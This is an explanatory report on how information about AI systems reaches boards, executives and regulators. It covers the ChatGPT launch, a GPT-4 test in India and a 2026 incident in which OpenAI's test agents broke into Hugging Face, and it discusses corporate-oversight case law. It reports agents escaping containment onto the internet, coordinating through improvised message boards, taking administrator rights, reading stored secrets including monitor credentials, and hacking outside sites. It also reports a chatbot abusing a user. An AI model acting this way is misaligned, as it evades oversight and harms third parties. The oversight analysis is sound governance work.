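# How boards, executives and regulators learn what deployed AI systems are doing

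## What boards, executives and regulators need to know, and how they miss it

The people responsible for an AI system rarely operate it. Information about what the system does comes first from engineers, users and computer logs, and then has to reach the executives who run the company, the directors who supervise them, and the regulators who enforce the law. How and when it reaches them matters because companies change their systems often and can release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) to the public overnight. Two episodes from 2022, both involving the AI company OpenAI, show how a board can miss such a release.

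### The launch of ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Helen Toner sat on the nonprofit board that controlled the company. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she told a podcast, The TED AI Show, in May 2024, as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She presented the launch as one example of how Sam Altman, the chief executive, had withheld information from the board for years. When directors grew concerned, she said, he could always produce "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation". A further complaint, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, matters more for oversight. It was that Altman had given the board inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

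Toner has a stake in how the firing is judged, because she was one of the four directors who fired Altman in November 2023. He was back within days. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board that replaced hers, answered the podcast by pointing to an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI says a committee of directors retained the firm in December 2023. The reviewers attributed the firing to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, and Taylor stressed that concerns about product safety had not prompted it. This explains why the directors acted but not what they knew about ChatGPT.

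In a written reply quoted by Business Insider, Taylor and a fellow director, the economist Larry Summers, said that ChatGPT began as a research project and ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This bears more on how important the launch was than on whether anyone told the board. It is also slightly at odds with a later Bloomberg interview, discussed in the commentary *OpenAI #10*, in which Altman said that he had expected ChatGPT to do well from the start and had "forced" colleagues to ship it when they thought it was not ready. Arguably, a chief executive who overrules staff on whether a product is ready should tell the board, even if the underlying model is not new.

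Still, both sides may be describing the same events correctly. ChatGPT gave the public new access to an existing model. Whether the board hears about such a launch depends on the reporting threshold, the level of severity at which a matter must be reported. The directors would hear about ChatGPT in advance if the threshold were "a new product that anyone can use", but not if it were "a new model".

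The dispute resurfaced in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Toner repeated her account under oath in a video deposition, saying she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the company had not discussed the broad release of ChatGPT with the board, according to AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman*. Zilis advised Musk and has four children with him, but Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* calls her a key witness for both sides, since she had also voted for a Microsoft contract that Musk was attacking.

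Altman testified on 12 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he disputed having misled his colleagues and said the firing came from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Musk had sued over the company's charitable purpose, so the verdict does little to settle who told the directors what.

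### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, shares a safety body with it, the Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft's paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the two companies set up the review process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crosses a threshold must go through review before its first release or before either company builds it into a further product. Staff document in detail the risks they have found and what they have done about them, and the review includes an effort to discover what the model can do. Microsoft then separately reviews the finished product.

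Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without that clearance, before the model's public release in March 2023, according to an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026. The users did not know what they were testing. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes the investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Altman did not mention the test at a board meeting, and Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally afterward. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, described the episode as "kind of completely ignored".

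Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, cited the tests at the 2026 trial as a sign of OpenAI's drift from research towards products.

It is harder to establish who at OpenAI knew about the test, and when. Madhyamam reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time, which would excuse Altman's silence at the meeting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists the test among the things he failed to tell the board, which implies that he knew. It adds that in winter 2022 he told directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved one. It is also uncertain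 whether OpenAI advised Microsoft against the Indian test. The Wall Street Journal reported a warning from OpenAI about the rollout of the Bing chatbot in general, which Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarizes. Later retellings may have confused the rollout with the test.

One public sign of trouble in India was a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, in which a user named Deepa Gupta said that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had turned abusive. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reproduces the replies Gupta quoted, including "No one will listen to you or believe you." Ben Schmidt, who found the thread three months later, observed that the Microsoft representative who answered it had "no idea what's going on". By then the columnist Kevin Roose had put a similar conversation with the new Bing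 on the front page of The New York Times, and Microsoft soon capped the length of chats. Mollman could not authenticate the replies Gupta quoted, and it is uncertain which model produced them. Microsoft said only that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, in a statement printed in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*.

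### What each audience decides

Information stopped at a different point in each case. Altman knew that ChatGPT was coming but, according to Toner, the directors did not. In India the product went to users before the safety board had cleared it, and the public waited years for confirmation. It is more useful to ask what a given person had the power to do, and what they needed to know to do it, than to ask whether "the company" knew.

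Executives run a system and can stop it. They need to know what it can do now, whom it reaches, what permissions it has and who last changed any of these. They need this information before a change takes effect, or within hours of something going wrong. If an executive learns of an abusive chatbot from a quarterly summary, it is too late to prevent the harm.

A board oversees the executives, who run the company. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, explained this division to the jury in Oakland. Piedmont Exedra reports that he also gave his opinion, assuming the facts Musk's side alleged, that a board cannot accept a release without a safety review even if the model turns out to be safe. If that is right, directors need less technical detail than executives, but they do need to know whether the company followed its own rules, what risks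 the executives chose to accept, and whether they can trust what the executives tell them. McCauley told the same jury that the directors had "real doubts" on that last point.

Whatever minimum their legal duties may set, directors need notice before the company takes any step it cannot easily reverse, such as a public launch. A board that hears of a launch afterwards has lost its chance to object. Directors should also learn within days if someone has skipped a required review.

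Regulators enforce the duties companies owe to the public, so they need to know that a system reached people, what it exposed them to, and whether the company kept its promises to the authorities. An incident report is most useful to them while they can still warn others, so even a few days' delay matters, and they may need to hear about a dangerous capability before release. Microsoft argued much the same in its 2023 paper, which called for developers and regulators to share information so that important developments "can be acted upon swiftly". Microsoft also wrote in the paper that the joint board had reviewed GPT-4. That is compatible with The New Yorker's account, in which the test came before the review, but an official who read only Microsoft's statement would not have learned the order of events.

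### Capabilities that escape notice

A live capability is something an AI system can do now for its users, whether or not anyone has announced it. It can go unreported because the people who know about it think it is too minor to pass on. The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 is an example, if Taylor and Summers are right about how OpenAI saw the product at the time.

A capability is quietly enabled when a default setting, a vendor update, a new permission or a changed instruction adds it without notice to those responsible. Suppose a law firm's assistant can only read documents until an update from the supplier lets it send email as well. Nobody at the firm chose this, and the partners find out when a client replies to one of its emails. Suppliers can make such changes by default. Microsoft, for example, mentions in its 2023 paper that it had turned on a content filter by default for the Llama 2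 models it hosts. That default added a safeguard, but a supplier can add a capability in the same way.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that developed it, including for research, training and testing. For example, the company's engineers might use an unreleased model to write code. Such a model has no outside customers to complain about it and no launch to prompt a report, though it may be more capable than anything the company sells.

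Real cases do not always fit a single category. The people running the Indian test considered it an experiment, but anyone typing into Bing was using a live product.

### Where the time goes

An event goes through several stages before outsiders hear of it. The first is detection, when a person or a monitoring tool picks up a sign of the event. The second is recognition, when someone realizes that the sign matters. The third is escalation, which means passing the matter to someone with more authority to decide on it. After that decision, the organization notifies regulators, customers or the public.

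Gupta's complaint was detected but went no further, because the representative who read it had no means of recognizing what it was. News of the Indian test did reach a director, but through a chance remark rather than an escalation procedure. Information can also be lost, softened or delayed as it passes up a hierarchy, deliberately or not, which is called information filtering. Toner accuses Altman of filtering on purpose, but the miscommunication Altman describes would count as filtering too. Companies have mostly decided for themselves what to tell the public. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI introduced a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting model behaviour that it considers unexpected or concerning. This came after an incident that year involving Hugging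 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The tools sold to reduce delay usually speed up detection, but faster detection may not get the news to a risk committee or regulator any sooner. Suppose that after a vendor update, an insurer's claims assistant begins to approve small payments without human sign-off. An engineer spots this on day 6. The risk analyst has a backlog and takes eight days to reach the alert, then two more to write it up for the risk committee, which doesn't meet until day 30. The lawyers notify the regulator three days after that.

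| Day on which each stage is complete | As things stand | Faster detection | Faster decision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Recognition | 14 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Escalation | 16 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Decision | 30 | 30 | 17 | 11 |
| Outside notice | 33 | 33 | 20 | 14 |

The insurer buys a monitor that catches the change on the day it happens, but the regulator still hears on day 33 because the case now waits 20 days for the committee instead of 14. Without the monitor, having the committee decide by telephone the day after escalation would save 13 days. With both measures the total falls to 14 days, six fewer than with the telephone decision alone. The monitor could also be worth buying if the analyst had the authority to suspend the assistant herself, because the improper payments would then end six days sooner, regardless of when the committee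 meets.

People who want leadership and regulators to learn sooner disagree about where to put the effort. Some would strengthen reporting through management to the board, arguing that the managers who run a system know it best and must answer for what they pass on. Others would put every change to a system through change control, a procedure in which staff describe, assess, approve and record the change before it takes effect. They would also maintain an inventory of the AI systems in use, with their owners, purposes and permissions. A third group favours incident reporting, in which staff report harm and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) quickly and without fear of blame. A fourth distrusts the management chain and wants an independent channel to the board or a regulator that bypasses the managers whose work is in question. A fifth would have AI companies disclose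 their internal deployment to governments, which might otherwise not learn of a powerful system until it goes on sale.

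## What OpenAI's leaders knew, and when, in the 2026 Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the damage came from a model OpenAI used only for its own research. This was therefore internal deployment, and OpenAI's leaders depended on their own staff and monitoring tools to learn of the break-in.

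Some of those staff had noticed signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach. The dates come mainly from two OpenAI accounts of its own conduct: a technical report published on 26 August, which includes a log timed to the minute, and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they cannot confirm what staff knew before then.

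### Warnings from May to early July

On 26 May, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in a way the company had not intended. OpenAI says an internal team noticed instances of disallowed access at about the same time. The team also saw an agent using a message board that agents on separate tasks had improvised to leave notes for one another. The first note dates from 12 May, so staff noticed the board within about two weeks. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whom it told.

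The news would have been most useful to whoever was planning the next training run. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that run to 11 June, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. The new model, apparently the one that later led the attack, could learn from what earlier agents had written on the board. If managers knew about the board, they had sixteen days to prevent this.

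On Saturday 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a test in which models are told to hack will produce activity that looks like hacking, so such alerts are easy to explain away. The responders also seem to have missed a more serious breach from the evening before, when agents took administrator rights on an internal server. OpenAI lists the unauthorized accounts only among its findings of 5 July.

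By late on 4 July, the agents' activity had overloaded that server and taken it down. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer.

But the leaders in charge of this response did not know that the message board existed, and did not grasp the significance of agents communicating. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect. The leaders could reasonably think they had repaired a security hole. Had they known about the board and understood its significance, they would have had to ask why agents on separate tasks were helping one another get around the company's restrictions, and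 whether they would do so again.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, which was late afternoon on 7 July in San Francisco. The time difference may explain why Redwood Research dates the start of the ExploitGym experiments to 8 July.

OpenAI conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI qualified both statements as hindsight, but the second comes closer to admitting fault, since almost any signal could have led to an earlier response. In the post, OpenAI also listed weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings among the causes of the incident.

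### From the breach to the public statement

Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, according to OpenAI's log. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack, by Redwood Research's count. OpenAI noticed none of this at the time. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, ran on much of its other work but not on these tests.

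OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and at least nine days before the alert it actually received. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective review. Without that knowledge, the monitors might have missed the attack. Still, the agents were discussing their plans in plain language, which would have given a monitor plenty of relevant text to analyze.

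Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure, but did not name OpenAI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected the announcement with the agents that responders had found controlling an internal server less than two weeks earlier.

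The alert that finally led OpenAI to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and OpenAI says these attacks played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, that alert would not have sounded. Responders began shutting down the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

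On 20 July, responders found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had saved. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

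Anonymous sources gave Reuters a slightly different account. According to Fox Business' retelling, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, OpenAI realized on 16 July what had happened, after reading Hugging Face's post. If so, it waited four days to tell the victim and five to tell the public. But a longer version of the Reuters story, carried by CTech, cites two sources who said only that OpenAI realized some time after the post, which is compatible with 20 July. The later date is more plausible, because a company that knew its own agents were the attackers would have had little reason to make a customer's enquiry on 17 July. OpenAI told Reuters that its reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

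### How long each stage took

The table gives the delay between the main events, using UTC where OpenAI has published a time.

| From | To | Delay | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team sees disallowed internet access, about 26 May | OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | About 40 days | Recognition and probably escalation |
| Alert of 27 June | OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | 8 days | Recognition |
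| Agents first extract Hugging Face data, 11 July, 04:38 | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours | Detection |
| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | OpenAI finds the connection, 20 July | 4 days | Recognition |
| Alert at OpenAI, 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Possibly nothing: responders were investigating |
| OpenAI finds the connection, 20 July | Notice to Hugging Face, 20 July | Same day | Nothing |
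| Notice to Hugging Face, 20 July | Public statement, 21 July | 1 day | Nothing |

The intervals overlap, so they do not add up to a total. From the late-May observation to the public statement took about 56 days.

The label "escalation" for late May is an inference. If the team reported what it saw and a manager dismissed it, the manager failed to recognize the problem. If the team told nobody senior, it either thought the matter trivial or had no clear place to report it. The only certainty is that the knowledge did not reach the people who needed it on 5 July. The failure may have been in communication between teams rather than from staff to managers. A rule requiring staff to report serious matters to their superiors might not fix this, because the leaders handling the outage needed to hear from colleagues who had investigated a different alert.

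On 27 June the alert reached people who could advise on whether to stop the run, and they misjudged it. Sending every such alert to an executive might have led to a different answer, but only if the executive understood it better than the specialists did. Comparing the alert with the May observation would have been a stronger remedy, because disallowed internet access, agents cooperating across separate tasks and movement through the internal network are more alarming together than separately.

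Stopping that particular run might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The attack came from tests that began in July, after OpenAI had wiped the message board, and the agents built a new one within a day or so of the restart. Keeping the tests stopped until someone understood why the agents had behaved this way would have helped. OpenAI could have done this on 27 June, and could have justified it more easily on 5 July, when it had already taken the server down.

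If OpenAI is right about its monitors, better detection after the restart could also have prevented the breach. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but the intrusion had ended a week earlier, so faster disclosure could not have prevented it.

All three alerts also came on a weekend, and the 5 July alert fell during the Independence Day holiday. The 19 July alert arrived at about five in the morning, San Francisco time. OpenAI has not said whether staffing affected its response.

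### When executives and the board heard

OpenAI has published no date on which its executives first heard of the agents' behaviour. In its technical report, OpenAI says that teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response, which it mobilized after identifying the scope of the activity. Those regular reports therefore began no earlier than 19 July. This account does not establish whether someone told an executive about the administrator-level compromise on 5 July or about the sightings in May.

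Altman knew by 21 July at the latest, when he announced OpenAI's responsibility. An anonymous source quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the company had briefed the Trump administration before the announcement. A company is unlikely to tell the government that its AI has attacked another firm without first telling its chief executive, so Altman and his closest colleagues probably knew by 20 July or early on the 21st.

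OpenAI's directors supervise safety through the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls and their effects. The company had linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident only a day earlier, so either the briefings had begun before then, over the internal compromise, or "regularly" described what OpenAI intended to do. The statement describes briefings about controls, which a director could receive without learning that staff had let a suspicious run continue in June.

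OpenAI has not said when the committee first heard of the May and June warnings. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) on 24 July that the committee was overseeing OpenAI's review of the incident. The day before, Greg Brockman, the company's president, avoided journalists' questions by saying the investigation was still going on. In a 28 July update, OpenAI said it would take the completed review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders.

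The missing dates affect who is to blame. If executives learned on 5 July that the company's own models had taken control of an internal server, they had two days to delay the restart, and the decision to go ahead was theirs, at least by default. If they first heard on 20 July, staff had either kept a serious compromise from them for fifteen days or judged it below the reporting threshold. Executives could hardly decide whether to resume the tests without knowing why the tests had stopped.

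OpenAI has not said who approved the restart. In August it promised to clarify who can stop a run, who can approve restarting it, and when to escalate, which suggests that these responsibilities were unclear in July. Perhaps nobody thought the restart needed approval, since the server was working again.

The public learned the full story much later than the committee did. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI did not indicate that staff had seen warnings. It said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which is accurate about the alert of 19 July but omits Hugging Face's part in revealing the connection. At Black Hat on 5 August, OpenAI described how its agents had behaved since May, but Willison's timeline of the talk has no entry for the alert of 27 June. OpenAI described that alert in the report of 26 August, 60 days after the on-call staff had given their advice.

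Legal investigations may reveal more dates. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and Sabin reports that other state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents. Emails and incident tickets would show whether the team that made the late-May observations reported them, and to whom.

### Later cases

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering its part in it. Other cases came to light more slowly.

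| Case at OpenAI | Event | Discovery by OpenAI | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| German wiki | Under way by 19 June | Date not given | By 7 September |
| US government websites | Apparently before 20 July | During a later review | 25 September |
| Containment failure | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | 25 September |

Agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as another message board. On 19 June, one of them remarked that someone was deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI kept the episode quiet for weeks while it dealt with the Hugging Face incident. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that when OpenAI responded, it did not say what it had known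 or when.

OpenAI defended itself by saying that the two cases belonged in different categories. It had treated Hugging Face as a security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others, and the wiki as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing misalignment. That is a fair point about the rules, but it means that how an event is handled depends heavily on the label staff give it. Agents building an unauthorized message board had also been an early sign of the Hugging Face attack, so treating the behaviour as less urgent was risky. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months.

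On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company discovered this in a continuing review and found no access to non-public information. OpenAI did not say when the visits took place. However, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) states that before the 25 September report on the containment failure, OpenAI had acknowledged no agent activity after 20 July. If the government visits also took place by that date, the public learned of them at least 67 days later.

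Outsiders again discovered part of what had happened. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also covered the attempt. The department found no effect on its systems. Transluce had also told OpenAI new details about agents on government sites, so the company's own review was not catching everything.

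Sabin notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic's announcement was public by 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that one company's disclosure may prompt others to search their own logs.

OpenAI was quicker to detect the containment failure of 20 September, in which an agent meant to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half hours more, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In August OpenAI had said that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It is unclear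 whether this alert was classed as most severe, or whether a person or the software eventually stopped the run.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), so it began on the day of the failure. In July, the company did not stop all training and use of the model chiefly responsible until the 25th, five days after connecting its agents with Hugging Face. It also paused some of its other training for two weeks from late July, but did not announce this until 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The September pause became public after five days.

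Even so, OpenAI may not have found everything its agents did that weekend. Transluce reported evidence that one of them had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about it when his article appeared on the 26th.

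## The case for reporting through management to the board

OpenAI's executives, an internal advisory group and a board committee all help oversee safety. Yet in July 2026, the leaders handling an outage did not know what their colleagues had found. Most company lawyers, and the associations that train directors, would repair the chain of reports from staff to executives to the board. They would be reluctant to bypass it because they think managers contribute something nobody else can.

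A company that runs AI agents generates far more alerts than a director could read, and most are harmless, so somebody who knows the system has to pick out the ones that matter. William Allen, the Delaware judge who decided *Caremark* in 1996, accepted that directors need not have "detailed information about all aspects of the operation of the enterprise" (quoted in Strine 2019, *Marchand v. Barnhill*).

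Directors can also question a manager who signs a report, and dismiss one who misleads them. Officers have their own legal duties and a professional reputation to lose. The law lets directors rely in good faith on what officers tell them, and *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, explains that this depends on someone being accountable for the information. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) advises boards to confirm that management has named an owner for each AI system.

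They also warn that directors with their own sources of data may start second-guessing decisions that belong to managers. If directors decide which test runs to stop, they will later have to judge their own decisions, and the company will no longer have independent oversight.

### The duty of oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires directors to try to keep themselves informed. *Caremark* concerned a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referring patients. Under the ruling, as the state's Supreme Court later restated it, directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting to them, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it or what it shows.

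Both grounds require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties. Even gross negligence is not enough. Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, wrote that the board must at least "try". He added that he was examining whether the directors had made an honest effort to have a reporting system, not judging in hindsight how well it had worked.

Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf. Judges usually rule only on whether a case may proceed, and in doing so they take the shareholders' factual allegations as true. A claim against Meta's directors and officers, heard in July 2025, was perhaps the first of its kind against a public company's director to reach trial, according to a post by Yehonatan Shiman on a Columbia Law School blog. The accounts of Blue Bell and the 737 MAX below therefore come from complaints by shareholders and the company records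 they obtained, and have not been tested at trial.

### What reached management and what reached the board

In 2015 the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries recalled all its products after a listeria outbreak in which three people died. *Marchand* is the shareholders' suit that followed. The complaint compared the company's test results with the minutes of its board meetings.

| Date | What managers knew | What directors heard |
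|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Five positive tests for listeria | Nothing about listeria |
| January 2014 | Positive results from an outside laboratory on the 20th and 24th | Nothing about listeria at the meeting on the 29th |
| April 2014 | More listeria, and three tests for other bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of the plants, and a good report from a Texas environmental regulator |
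| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, reaching ten by the end of the year | A sanitation audit had gone well |
| 13–21 February 2015 | Texas health officials found listeria in Blue Bell samples, and the company's own swabs were positive | Nothing about listeria at the meeting on the 19th |
| 23–25 February 2015 | The company began a limited recall on the 23rd | First discussion, on the 25th |

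Blue Bell's managers reported selectively to the board, passing on the good news. The directors argued in their defence that regulators inspected the plants, that employees had safety manuals, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine let the case proceed. He replied that managers touch on operations at almost any board meeting, so these briefings could not count as a system for monitoring food safety. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule about which results managers had to pass on.

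Boeing's directors heard more, but mostly from one man. For her ruling in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021) adopted the shareholders' account. According to that account, middle managers dealt with employees' concerns about aircraft, which went to an internal Safety Review Board that had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the 737 MAX factory wrote to the head of the programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Some complaints of this kind reached senior executives, but none reached the directors.

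A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about it a week later. In half a page, he said the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS, the flight-control software that had pushed the plane's nose down. On 12 November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. After a director forwarded him a summary of the news, Muilenburg told the board that the article was "categorically false". The directors first met about the crash on 23 November, in a call that Muilenburg had described as optional. In February they decided to postpone any investigation of their own. A second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

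Zurn allowed the claim on both grounds. The board had no system for overseeing aircraft safety, and it had allegedly ignored a red flag. The second ground is more troubling for defenders of reporting through management, because the directors had a newspaper's account that conflicted with the chief executive's, and they accepted his.

Boeing's November 2021 settlement brought the company $237.5 million and a new reporting system, which Zurn (2026) describes in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. A board committee on aerospace safety met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Managers had to notify directors of a significant safety incident within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.

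The system had a severe test on 5 January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 at 15,000 feet. The safety committee met within a day, and some of its members planned to join an inspection of the factory, which took place on 18 January. The directors' first response was much faster than in 2018, when the board took 25 days to hold a telephone call. Circumstances may explain part of the difference, since the 2024 accident happened over Oregon and the American regulator grounded planes within hours.

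Better reporting did not prevent the accident. Factory workers had taken out four bolts to make a repair, then did not put them back or record removing them. Directors had received regular updates on poor record-keeping as a general risk, but they could not have learned about this aircraft through management, because no manager had a record to pass on.

Boeing shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, quote her remark that the complaint contained 95 pages about routine reports to the board. She worried that the shareholders were turning good practice into evidence of disloyalty. Her concern is reasonable, because directors would have a reason to ask for fewer warnings if every warning in a board paper could later support a lawsuit. Debevoise's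 *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) reads the decision as guidance for other boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, keep escalation working and record what directors did about each problem.

But the ruling is better evidence that reporting protects directors than that it protects passengers. After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration alleged 97 failures to comply with its rules, even though the company's reports to the board were thorough by then.

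### Officers, and cases about AI

The duty of oversight originally fell on directors. Travis Laster, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers owe it too. The officer in that case was David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources. Millard, Frank and colleagues write in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims* that the shareholders had adequately alleged that he consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment.

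Lawyers concluded that an officer must pass serious warnings upward. Hughes Hubbard's *McDonald's Corporate Officers Served a Combo of Duties* extends this duty to serious misconduct outside the officer's own area. That would be a useful rule at an AI company, where the person who notices an agent on the internet may not be in charge of the test. But the rule covers senior executives, and the people who saw OpenAI's first warnings may all have been more junior. Even an officer it covers does not act in bad faith by honestly misjudging a warning.

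Laster dismissed the McDonald's suit on 1 March 2023, five weeks after his ruling on officers (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023). But in September 2025 the court let most of the oversight claims proceed against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug company accused of neglecting federal drug rules (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*).

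Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) write in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that, as of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about the risks of AI. The nearest case may be one covered in Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor Shareholder Does Not Show Presuit Demand Was Futile* (2024). A shareholder alleged that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent from pooling customer data to train AI. The judge dismissed the suit because the shareholder should first have asked the board to sue, and so did not decide the question of AI oversight.

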